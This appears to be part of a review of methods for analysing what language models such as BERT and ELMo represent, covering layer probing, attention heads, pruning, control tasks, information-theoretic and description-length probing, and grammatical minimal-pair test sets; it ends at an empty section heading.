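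Δ_ℓ = Score(P_ℓ) − Score(P_{ℓ−1})

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, for ℓ from 1 to the top layer

If layer 1 improved the score by 6 points, layer 10 by 2 and the other layers by none, the expected layer would be (1 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 3.25. Many easy examples can therefore keep the expected layer low even if the hard ones need a much higher layer.

On the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was generally spread across the network. Named entities fit the order less well. The abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but in the results section many could be classified from layer 1, and the rest gradually over later layers.

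For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many of the labels.

The order is also an average, and in a single sentence a supposedly later step can correct an earlier one. In a sentence with the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. Once its semantic role was clear, as the thing that someone "smoked", they reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team.

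Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) found a different pattern in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, when they trained linear probes on individual layers of six models for seventeen tasks. On the tasks with earlier published results, the best layers of BERT-large averaged 85.1, compared with 59.9 for word vectors that ignore context and 83.4 for the best specialised systems without pre-training. The most transferable layers, meaning those that gave the best results across tasks, were the first layer in recurrent models and the middle layers in Transformers.

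Rogers and colleagues also cite these experiments as evidence that probes cannot recover the labels of distant nodes in a syntax tree. The original results are less clear-cut. In predicting the label of a word's great-grandparent node, a linear probe on ELMo scored 67.5, but a probe with a small LSTM scored 85.0. The probe's LSTM could have learned the missing information from the task, so it is hard to tell how much was in ELMo's vectors.

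The findings in the primer conflict over which layers hold information about parts of speech and chunks, which are short phrases without internal structure. Tenney and colleagues place basic syntactic information in the early layers. Jawahar and colleagues also found the lower layers more useful for chunking and the middle ones for parsing. But Liu and colleagues found the middle layers best for both part-of-speech tagging and chunking. Rogers and colleagues report all three results, note that the studies used different sets of tasks, and leave the question open.

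Different measures are probably part of the reason too. Liu and colleagues looked for the best single layer, whereas the expected layer shows where scores improve. Both results would be correct if most tags became decodable in the first few layers and accuracy kept rising slightly until the middle. In the sentences that Tenney and colleagues examined, 89% of the part-of-speech tags were correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context, and the expected layer does not count these.

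Rogers and colleagues are more critical of a broader claim by Jawahar and colleagues, who place surface features in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Only one of the semantic tasks used by Jawahar and colleagues had its best result in the last layer. Performance on three others peaked around the middle and then fell considerably. Rogers and colleagues find wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in the middle layers. In BERT-base, for example, the structural probe reconstructed tree depth best from layers 6 to 9, and Goldberg found the best subject-verb agreement around layers 8 and 9.

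Later work weakened the pipeline claim. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a monolingual and a multilingual model, but information about each task was spread over several layers. Nouns and adjectives became harder to identify in the later layers, so even part-of-speech tagging has no single location. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer at a time and found an order of importance that partly differs from the pipeline. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the studies by Tenney and Jawahar and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation was inconclusive. They found stronger regularities when they also considered a word's position, and doubted that depth was the best way to explain how BERT works.

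Researchers still use the two methods from 2019, now often on much larger models. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to trace how a tree builds up from layer to layer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the structural probe and an extension that also predicts the type and direction of each connection. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a separate matrix B with 64 dimensions at every layer and uses the resulting distances as measurements. It then uses a regression to estimate, for each layer, how much the distance between two words differs between bare and infinitival constructions. This question is more specific than where syntax is located, and it does not assume that each linguistic task has its own layer.

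### What attention heads respond to

Attention weights connect pairs of words, so they seem an obvious place to look for grammatical relations. Rogers and colleagues compare two 2019 studies, by Clark and colleagues and by Htut and colleagues, that looked for heads that give high weight to words in particular syntactic positions. A simple baseline is important because an object usually comes shortly after its verb, and a head that always gives the most weight to a nearby word would often match the object by chance.

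Both studies found heads that beat such a baseline for direct objects. Their evidence for subjects, adverbs and adjectives varies, and they used different datasets and methods. Neither found a head that contains the complete tree, and Htut and colleagues could not extract full trees even when they supplied the correct root. However, Clark and colleagues found one head that resolves coreference as well as a rule-based system, which seems to require a lot of syntax.

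Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, studied the patterns of all 144 heads in BERT-base. They labelled about 400 maps of attention weights by hand and trained a network to classify the rest. There were five patterns:

- vertical, with most of the weight on the special markers that BERT adds to its input;
- diagonal, with the weight on the previous or next word;
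- a mixture of vertical and diagonal;
- block, with the weight inside each of two input sentences;
- heterogeneous, which varies with the input.

Only the heterogeneous pattern seemed likely to reflect interpretable linguistic features. Its share varied from 32% on one paraphrase task to 61% on another, and these are upper limits. The primer, which three of the study's four authors wrote, puts the share below 50%, which is too low for some tasks.

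The markers receive much of the attention. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the marker between sentences as a way of doing nothing when its usual pattern does not apply. Many studies excluded the markers and analysed only attention between words. Their conclusions are unreliable if the markers affect the output. Other researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

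Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether a head with a linguistic function affects accuracy. In 473 sentences, they measured the attention between a word such as "agitated" and the person it describes. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209. They then disabled each of these heads by giving every word the same weight. Accuracy did not fall on any task, which suggests that the fine-tuned model did not rely on them.

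Disabling heads sometimes improved the results. The largest gain from a single head was 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the entire first layer raised one score by 3.2 points. These gains came on the two smallest datasets, and the best of 144 attempts will look good partly by chance. But disabling a random head also raised the score on average on both datasets, which picking the best attempt cannot explain.

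### Training, size and pruning

In the practical half of the primer, Rogers and colleagues report that the number of layers matters more than the number of heads, and that developers can drop the training task of predicting whether two sentences were neighbours without hurting BERT's performance. They describe three main ways to make BERT smaller. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the large one, quantization stores the weights less precisely, and pruning sets some of them to zero.

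TinyBERT, a distilled version of BERT, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT-base and 9.4 times faster, and keeps 96% of its performance. One quantized version of BERT is 13 times smaller and keeps 98%. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the developers tested the two models on different sets of tasks.

Pruning can also serve as a method of analysis. If a pruned network still works, the remaining parts must be enough for the task, and researchers can examine them to learn how the network does it. Voita and colleagues identified the functions of the attention heads in a translation Transformer and then pruned them. The syntactic and positional heads were the last to be removed. Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT first, using importance scores, and then examined the surviving heads. These were not only the heads with potentially linguistic patterns.

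Rogers and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the models and methods differ. The two networks also differed before any pruning. Voita and colleagues classified most heads in theirs as syntactic, while Prasanna and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads had only trivial patterns. The labels may explain some of this difference. Voita and colleagues count always favouring the next word as a positional function, but the five patterns above class a head that does this as diagonal, and therefore uninformative.

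Pruning also has a more general weakness, since it assumes that a piece of knowledge is in a particular head or layer. If two heads contain the same information, removing one has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information.

### Four directions for research

Rogers and colleagues ended with four recommendations. They wanted benchmarks that require verbal reasoning, because BERT had solved several existing ones through shortcuts in the data. They doubted that harder datasets would appear while researchers valued datasets less than new models. This was too pessimistic. Reasoning benchmarks have since become a large area of work, although designers still struggle to exclude shortcuts. They also asked for tests of the full range of linguistic competence, and named CheckList, a collection of behavioural tests, as a first step. Progress on this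 has been slower, and there is still no comprehensive test.

The third recommendation was to develop methods for teaching models to reason. The primer's example is a proposal to train BERT on quantifiers, conditionals and comparisons. Developers have made great progress on reasoning, but mostly by training much larger general models to work through problems in steps. The failures listed in the primer therefore can't be used to judge current systems.

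Finally, Rogers and colleagues wanted more research on what knowledge a model uses when it makes a prediction, since most researchers had studied only what knowledge it contains. Of the four recommendations, this one most influenced the analysis of language models. Interventions are now a standard method, but the studies from 2025 and 2026 show that they have not replaced probes.

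## Probing as an experiment with defined parts and controls

A probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model under study. Belinkov therefore divides a probing experiment into parts, gives each part a symbol, and sorts studies by the part they criticise or improve. Two studies of syntax in BERT can be classified separately, one under the choice of probe and the other under the choice of baseline.

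### The parts and their symbols

The original model f is trained on the original dataset D_O to map an input x to an output y, and PERF(f, D_O) is its performance on that task. At layer l, the model computes the representation f_l(x). Belinkov uses this symbol for any intermediate output, including attention weights.

The researcher chooses a property z, such as the part of speech, and needs a probing dataset D_P that labels each input with it. The probe g then learns to predict the property from the representation:

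g: f_l(x) ↦ z

If f classifies the sentiment of reviews, for example, y is "positive" or "negative", while z might be "noun" or "verb". The result of the experiment, usually an accuracy, is

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P)

All four items in the brackets can affect the result. A probe might score higher on BERT than on ELMo because of the architecture, but the two models also learned from different texts, so D_O differs as well. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train different architectures on the same data, or one architecture on different datasets, and Belinkov found few such experiments. The effect of the size of D_P had also received little study, although Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the data requirements of probing* that common probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to over 100,000.

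Some early researchers took a high probe score as a sign of a good representation, and others as a sign that the model stores the property in a readable form. They often left these terms undefined. Several also took a low score to mean that the property was absent, although a different probe might have found it.

### What to compare a score with

Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which nobody can answer without a comparison. Suppose a probe for English parts of speech is 87.8% accurate. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tested a baseline that looks up each word's label in the training data, and it was right 86% of the time, so the representations would have added less than two points. The same baseline scored 68% at naming the grammatical relation between two words, so 87.8% would be a considerable improvement on that task.

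An even simpler baseline always predicts the most frequent label. Many researchers also train the probe on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. If the probe does as well on these as on the model's representations, its score is no evidence that the model has learned anything from context.

A stricter baseline is a randomly initialized model, such as the untrained LSTM layer that Hewitt and Manning used. Probes do surprisingly well on such models because even random weights mix information about neighbouring words into each vector. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On the first layer, a probe for parts of speech scored 95.7% with the random weights and 97.8% with the trained ones, while a probe for labelling phrases scored 77.6%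 and 86.4%. Training these weights therefore added about two points to the part-of-speech score and almost nine to the phrase-labelling score.

Researchers also need an upper bound for the probe's score. They can use human performance, the best published result, or a separate model trained to predict z directly from the text. If the best such model scores 88, a probe that scores 87.8 has extracted nearly all the available information about z.

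### Control tasks and selectivity

All these baselines keep the labels and change the probe's input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) changed the labels instead. They were concerned that a probe with enough capacity could learn the task from D_P alone, regardless of the representation.

For English part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags in their data, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Run", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. It cannot learn the tag of a word that was not in the training data, which limits its score.

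Random tags don't work for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on, because the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. For this task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last word.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

SEL = PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand)

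D_P,Rand is the probing dataset with the random labels. Researchers train probes of the same architecture separately on each set of labels.

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on the first layer of ELMo, using almost 40,000 training sentences. The linear probe is a logistic regression classifier, like the one that Shi and colleagues trained on translation encoders:

softmax(A h + b)

The non-linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts a hidden layer in between:

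softmax(W_2 · max(0, W_1 h))

Here h is the representation of the word, and softmax turns the tag scores into probabilities. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
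| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the MLP also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and more than tripled selectivity. The hidden layers common at the time, which had several hundred units, were therefore much larger than the task required. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, but here it slightly reduced selectivity, to 4.1.

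Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorize, so it does not show whether the probe memorized anything when it learned the real tags. Hewitt and Liang looked for signs of memorization in the probes' errors. The MLP often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it picked up signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and combined them itself. However, the MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, so the errors do not clearly favour either probe.

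Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer has slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6 against 97.2) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors has almost the same accuracy as the second layer (96.3) but a selectivity of only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and the untrained network, and can use the word's identity to predict the tag. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy would not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

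For dependency edges, the more selective probe was less accurate. The MLP predicted 92.3% of the real edges and 93.0% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but predicted only 89.0% of the real edges correctly. (The paper's text gives this probe's selectivity as 16.7, but its table lists that value for the version with dropout.) Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax trees, and that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice despite its low selectivity.

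Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. This is probably because sentences, unlike words, rarely recur in a dataset. For sentences, Belinkov refers to control datasets, in which the property does not help with the model's original task.

### Simple probes and powerful probes

Many researchers preferred simple probes before anyone had measured selectivity. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) reasoned that a network's last layer has to produce information that a linear classifier can use, so a linear probe on an earlier layer can measure how close that layer is to doing the same. In their experiments, the classes became easier to separate with every layer.

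In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained networks to calculate nested arithmetic expressions and used probes to test hypotheses about how the networks did it. For each hypothesis, they worked out what the network's hidden state should contain at each step, then checked this with a probe. They warned that a complex probe might infer features that the network does not use.

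The argument from the last layer is less convincing for middle layers. The layers that follow them are not linear, so training does not particularly favour encoding the information in a linear form. Saphra and Lopez made a similar objection in 2019.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), recommends the opposite, which is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. It defines the purpose of probing as estimating the mutual information between the property and the representation:

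I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation, measured in bits, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The true value of H(z | h) is unknown, but researchers can measure a probe's cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which its predictions miss the correct labels. This consists of two parts:

cross-entropy = H(z | h) + KL(p ‖ q)

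The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. It can't be negative, and therefore:

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − cross-entropy

A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which brings the estimate closer to the true value, so deliberately using a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. On this definition, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task.

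The same theory also led them to doubt whether such estimates reveal anything about a model. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a function to data can't add information:

I(z; h) ≥ I(z; c(h)), for any function c

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. If every word in every context gets a unique vector, they can't contain less either, because one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. Uniqueness is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its syntax, and it would get the same result from any model that keeps the vectors distinct, even one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, but they did not define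 ease of extraction themselves.

### Control functions and information gain

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues used a control function c, which removes something from the representation. The information gain is the amount of information that is lost when this happens:

G(z, h, c) = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

Their control functions remove the context by replacing BERT's vector for a word with a fixed vector for that word. The fixed vector is either a static embedding from fastText or a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word. The gain then measures how much the context contributes.

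For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText left 0.39 bits and a probe on BERT left 0.23. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. The estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, with a maximum of 8.8% in Korean, and slightly negative in the other six. The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimates can be, because probes trained on limited data miss the true probabilities by different amounts.

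BERT did better on dependency relation labels, with a positive gain in all eleven languages and a maximum of 12.2% in English. These figures may understate what context contributes, since the experiment compared one multilingual BERT with separate fastText vectors for each language.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks directly. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words too.

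*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), defends Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They rearranged the same equations:

cross-entropy = H(z) − I(z; h) + KL(p ‖ q)

Because H(z) is fixed, cross-entropy can be low either because the representation contains a lot of information about the property or because the probe has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity with information gain, measuring both by cross-entropy. As estimates of mutual information, the two criteria have errors of almost the same form. With perfect randomization, the errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe. Belinkov therefore describes the criteria as almost equivalent, theoretically and empirically.

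The empirical evidence for this is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 probe settings on English, French and Spanish and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity, measured by accuracy, and information gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because two rankings by the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other cross-entropy, agree no better (0.06 to 0.18). But that comparison mainly shows that switching between accuracy and cross-entropy changes the ranking a great deal.

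The derivation also wrongly assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word has a fixed label and a probe can identify the word from its vector, which is how a linear probe could get 71.2% of the random tags right. Researchers therefore can't rely on the two criteria to select the same probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, questioning whether a score on random labels reflects the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. Judged by control tasks, it would be the least selective of the probes tested, but another of the paper's experiments indicated the opposite.

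### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can extract a property. In their setup, Alice has the representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow from the representations by a simple rule, a short message is enough. The measure is the length of the shortest message, called the minimum description length.

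One way to calculate it is the online code. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a type of probe and a training procedure, and they divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any model. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is:

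L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}}), for i from 1 to S − 1

In this formula, x stands for the representations, y for their labels, K for the number of possible labels, S for the number of blocks, and t_i for the number of examples sent by the end of block i. The probe trained on the first t_i examples assigns probability p_i to the labels of the next block. A label takes one bit to send if the probe assigns it a probability of 50%, and about ten bits if the probability is 0.1%. Voita and Titov ended the first block after 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total with each later block. If a probe learns well from few examples, most of the labels therefore take few bits to send.

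Their second method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The two methods gave similar results. Voita and Titov applied both to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table shows the results for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
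|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The variational method also removes unnecessary units during training. At layer 1, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 reversed when the probe started from a different random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

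Code length and selectivity rank these two layers differently. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1, so they are easier to extract there. Selectivity is higher at layer 2, where the difference between the code lengths for real and random tags is also greater (602 kilobits, compared with 419 at layer 1). Which layer represents parts of speech best therefore depends on whether "best" means ease of extraction or the advantage over random tags.

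### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, argued later in the same year that probing should take account of both a probe's accuracy and its simplicity. Three of its four authors had also worked on the paper that recommended the most powerful probe. Choosing for accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary part-of-speech tagging. A very simple probe can use little except the identity of the word, so choosing for simplicity alone favours the one-hot vectors.

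"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" (2020) proposed training many probes of different complexity on each representation and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how well simple and complex probes do on that representation.

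This requires a measure of complexity. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For other probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorize. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled the labels of individual occurrences, so the same word could have different labels, and they measured accuracy on the training data.

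Oddly, linear probes for parts of speech were more accurate on fastText and one-hot vectors than on BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, at every level of the nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attributed this to the task, since most words can be tagged without context. They then tried full dependency parsing, which depends on the whole sentence. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored higher than fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), which has only about 3,000 words of training data.

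These results still depend on how researchers measure complexity, and Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues describe measuring it as a very open problem. They similarly note that the length of the variational code depends on assumptions the researcher makes in advance about the probe's weights.

### Recommended conventions and current practice

At the end of the review, Belinkov gives researchers the following advice:

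- Define the original task, dataset and model, and also the probing task, dataset and classifier.
- Set lower and upper bounds for the score.
- Use a control task for properties of words, or a control dataset for properties of sentences.
- Measure the probe's complexity if the question is how easily a property can be extracted.
- Report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity when designing a new probe.
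- Intervene on the representations if the question is whether the model uses the property.
- Where possible, use a probe without parameters of its own.

Belinkov does not expect every study to do all of this. Some of the advice depends on the question, which is sensible because selectivity and code length can favour different layers. A probe without parameters can, for example, feed attention weights or distances between vectors into a parsing algorithm. This avoids the problem of what the probe has learned, although the parsing algorithm adds some complexity of its own. Even an experiment that follows all the advice can only find properties the researcher thought of in advance.

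Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This inference is too strong given the objections from 2020 and 2022.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to two large language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a patch, which copies a hidden state from the model's written reasoning into another run, will succeed. Patches using states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The study uses two controls to address this. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which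 a probe can learn only from the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position.

Selectivity in the study is a difference in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one. Measured against the shuffled labels, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes had therefore detected information beyond position. This also shows that control tasks can deal with confounding factors other than word identity, a question Belinkov had left open.

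*Refit the Probe* (2026) follows two of the recommendations, on small-scale formal tasks instead of natural language. It trains control probes of the same capacity, and it repeats one analysis with a non-linear probe to check that the result does not depend on using a linear one. On one task, Parity, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But this control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's because it shuffles labels between whole sequences, so nothing a probe memorizes from them can help it on new sequences. Selectivity here therefore measures how far the probe is above chance, but not how much it could have memorized.

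Two studies and a review are too few to establish how most researchers work, and their evidence is mainly about controls. They do show that researchers now use the term "selectivity" for comparisons with several kinds of random labels, so selectivity values are comparable only between studies that construct the labels the same way.

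## Challenge sets and judging a model by its outputs

A researcher can test a model by giving it chosen sentences and recording its answers. This avoids the main difficulty with probes, which is separating what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

The ACL tutorial by Belinkov and colleagues separates such behavioural studies from structural analysis, but the boundary is partly a convention. Its outline puts psycholinguistic methods and tests on formal languages under "other methods", although both often rely on a network's outputs. Another tutorial, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (2021), groups behavioural studies with methods that measure a neuron's importance for a prediction, which require access to the network's internals.

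### The case for behavioural evidence

Linguists study people's knowledge of syntax in the same way, by collecting judgements about sentences without access to the brain, as Linzen and Baroni (2020) point out in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*. Ordinary benchmarks can't replace such tests, because a translation system succeeds if it handles common constructions, while rare constructions often reveal most about the underlying rule. Linguistic theory helps researchers find these rare constructions. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), the theory describes the abilities that make up knowledge of a language, so researchers can use it to identify sentences that test a particular ability.

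Linzen and Baroni describe an experiment in which McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" The training examples fit two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The researchers then gave the networks "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The first rule, which is correct, produces "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the second produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

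Some of the architectures favoured the correct rule, but different random starting weights could change the outcome. In an earlier study of the same task, probes decoded both auxiliaries with high accuracy, whichever one the network relied on. Only the outputs distinguished the two rules, which is a good reason to examine behaviour first.

### Test suites in the 1990s

Developers tested language systems in this way long before neural networks became common. In 1996, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, in *TSNLP*, described a European project that had built test suites for English, French and German. They saw test suites as a complement to text corpora, which reflect naturally occurring language, and named four key properties:

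- Systematicity: the suite covers each phenomenon in depth and classifies every item by phenomenon.
- Control over data: items differ only in the feature under test, so the writers used a small vocabulary and short sentences, and avoided ambiguous words.
- Negative data: the suite includes ungrammatical items, to reveal whether a system accepts too much.
- Exhaustivity: the suite covers the full range of phenomena.

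The project's writers produced ungrammatical items by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words in a correct sentence. For instance, "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". By December 1995 they had about 5,000 items per language. The English suite had 1,582 grammatical and 3,036 ungrammatical items.

The project tried the French suite on a commercial grammar checker. The checker did well on agreement, but failed on complementation (which complements a verb or adjective requires) and often missed ungrammatical items. Unlike an average score on a corpus, such results show a developer what to repair.

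Challenge sets then became less popular for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the large-scale evaluation of statistical systems may have displaced them. When researchers took them up again, they still aimed for control over the data, but they usually concentrated on a few phenomena instead of trying to be exhaustive. By 2018 they were also using ungrammatical examples less than Lehmann and colleagues had. Minimal pairs reintroduced ungrammatical examples, since every pair contains one.

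### Six criteria for filing a challenge set

Belinkov and Glass classify challenge sets by task, linguistic phenomena, languages, size, construction method and evaluation. In 2018 most sets tested translation or natural language inference, perhaps because both tasks arguably require inferences at several linguistic levels.

The size of a challenge set depends largely on how it is built. Researchers who write examples by hand typically produce a few hundred, although one handwritten German-English translation suite has about 10,000. Automatic methods produce from several thousand to more than a million, but they tend to cover less fine-grained phenomena. With templates, in which a program fills slots from word lists, researchers can control the vocabulary, but the sentences are less natural.

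Researchers evaluate a system on a challenge set with its usual metric, with human judges, or with a proxy such as the probability it assigns to each of two sentences. The proxy is practical for very large sets, but it does not measure what the system would write.

### Subject-verb agreement

In a sentence that begins "The length of the forewings", the verb has to agree with "length". The plural "forewings" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that can lead a reader or a network to the wrong form.

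Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took their million-plus examples from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was right more than 99% of the time on new sentences. This figure means little on its own, because the last noun before the verb is the subject in most English sentences, so a network that always matched the verb to that noun would also score very well. Sentences with attractors are more informative, and accuracy was still 82% on those with four. The researchers needed such a large set because such sentences are rare.

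That network had received explicit training on verb number. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) examined LSTMs that had learned only to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the singular and plural forms. Accuracy was high in all four languages, and only moderately below that of people in Italian, the only language with a human comparison. When the researchers replaced the content words with others of the same category, as in "the colorless green ideas near the duck", so that meaning could not help, accuracy fell only slightly.

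### One minimal pair, step by step

A language model that reads from left to right assigns a sentence the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w_1, …, w_n) = Π_t P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

In the pair "The length of the forewings is small" and "The length of the forewings are small", the first five words are the same, so their probabilities cancel out. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 at the next position and "are" 0.03, the grammatical form is four times as probable there, and the model passes.

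Researchers can also compare the probabilities of the whole sentences, which include the last word. If "small" has a probability of 0.01 after "is" and 0.02 after "are", multiplying the verb and last-word probabilities gives 0.0012 for "is" and 0.0006 for "are". The model still passes, but the ratio falls from four to two. If "small" had a probability of 0.05 after "are", the ungrammatical sentence would have the higher probability (0.0015), even though the model gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one.

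Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, compare whole sentences because the method then works the same way whether the subject or the verb comes first. They use two scores, where s⁺ is the grammatical sentence, s⁻ the ungrammatical one and D the set of pairs:

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[P(s⁺) > P(s⁻)]

certainty = (1/|D|) Σ (ln P(s⁺) − ln P(s⁻))

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. In the example, the pair counts as correct and its certainty is ln 2, or about 0.69.

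### From translation to inference

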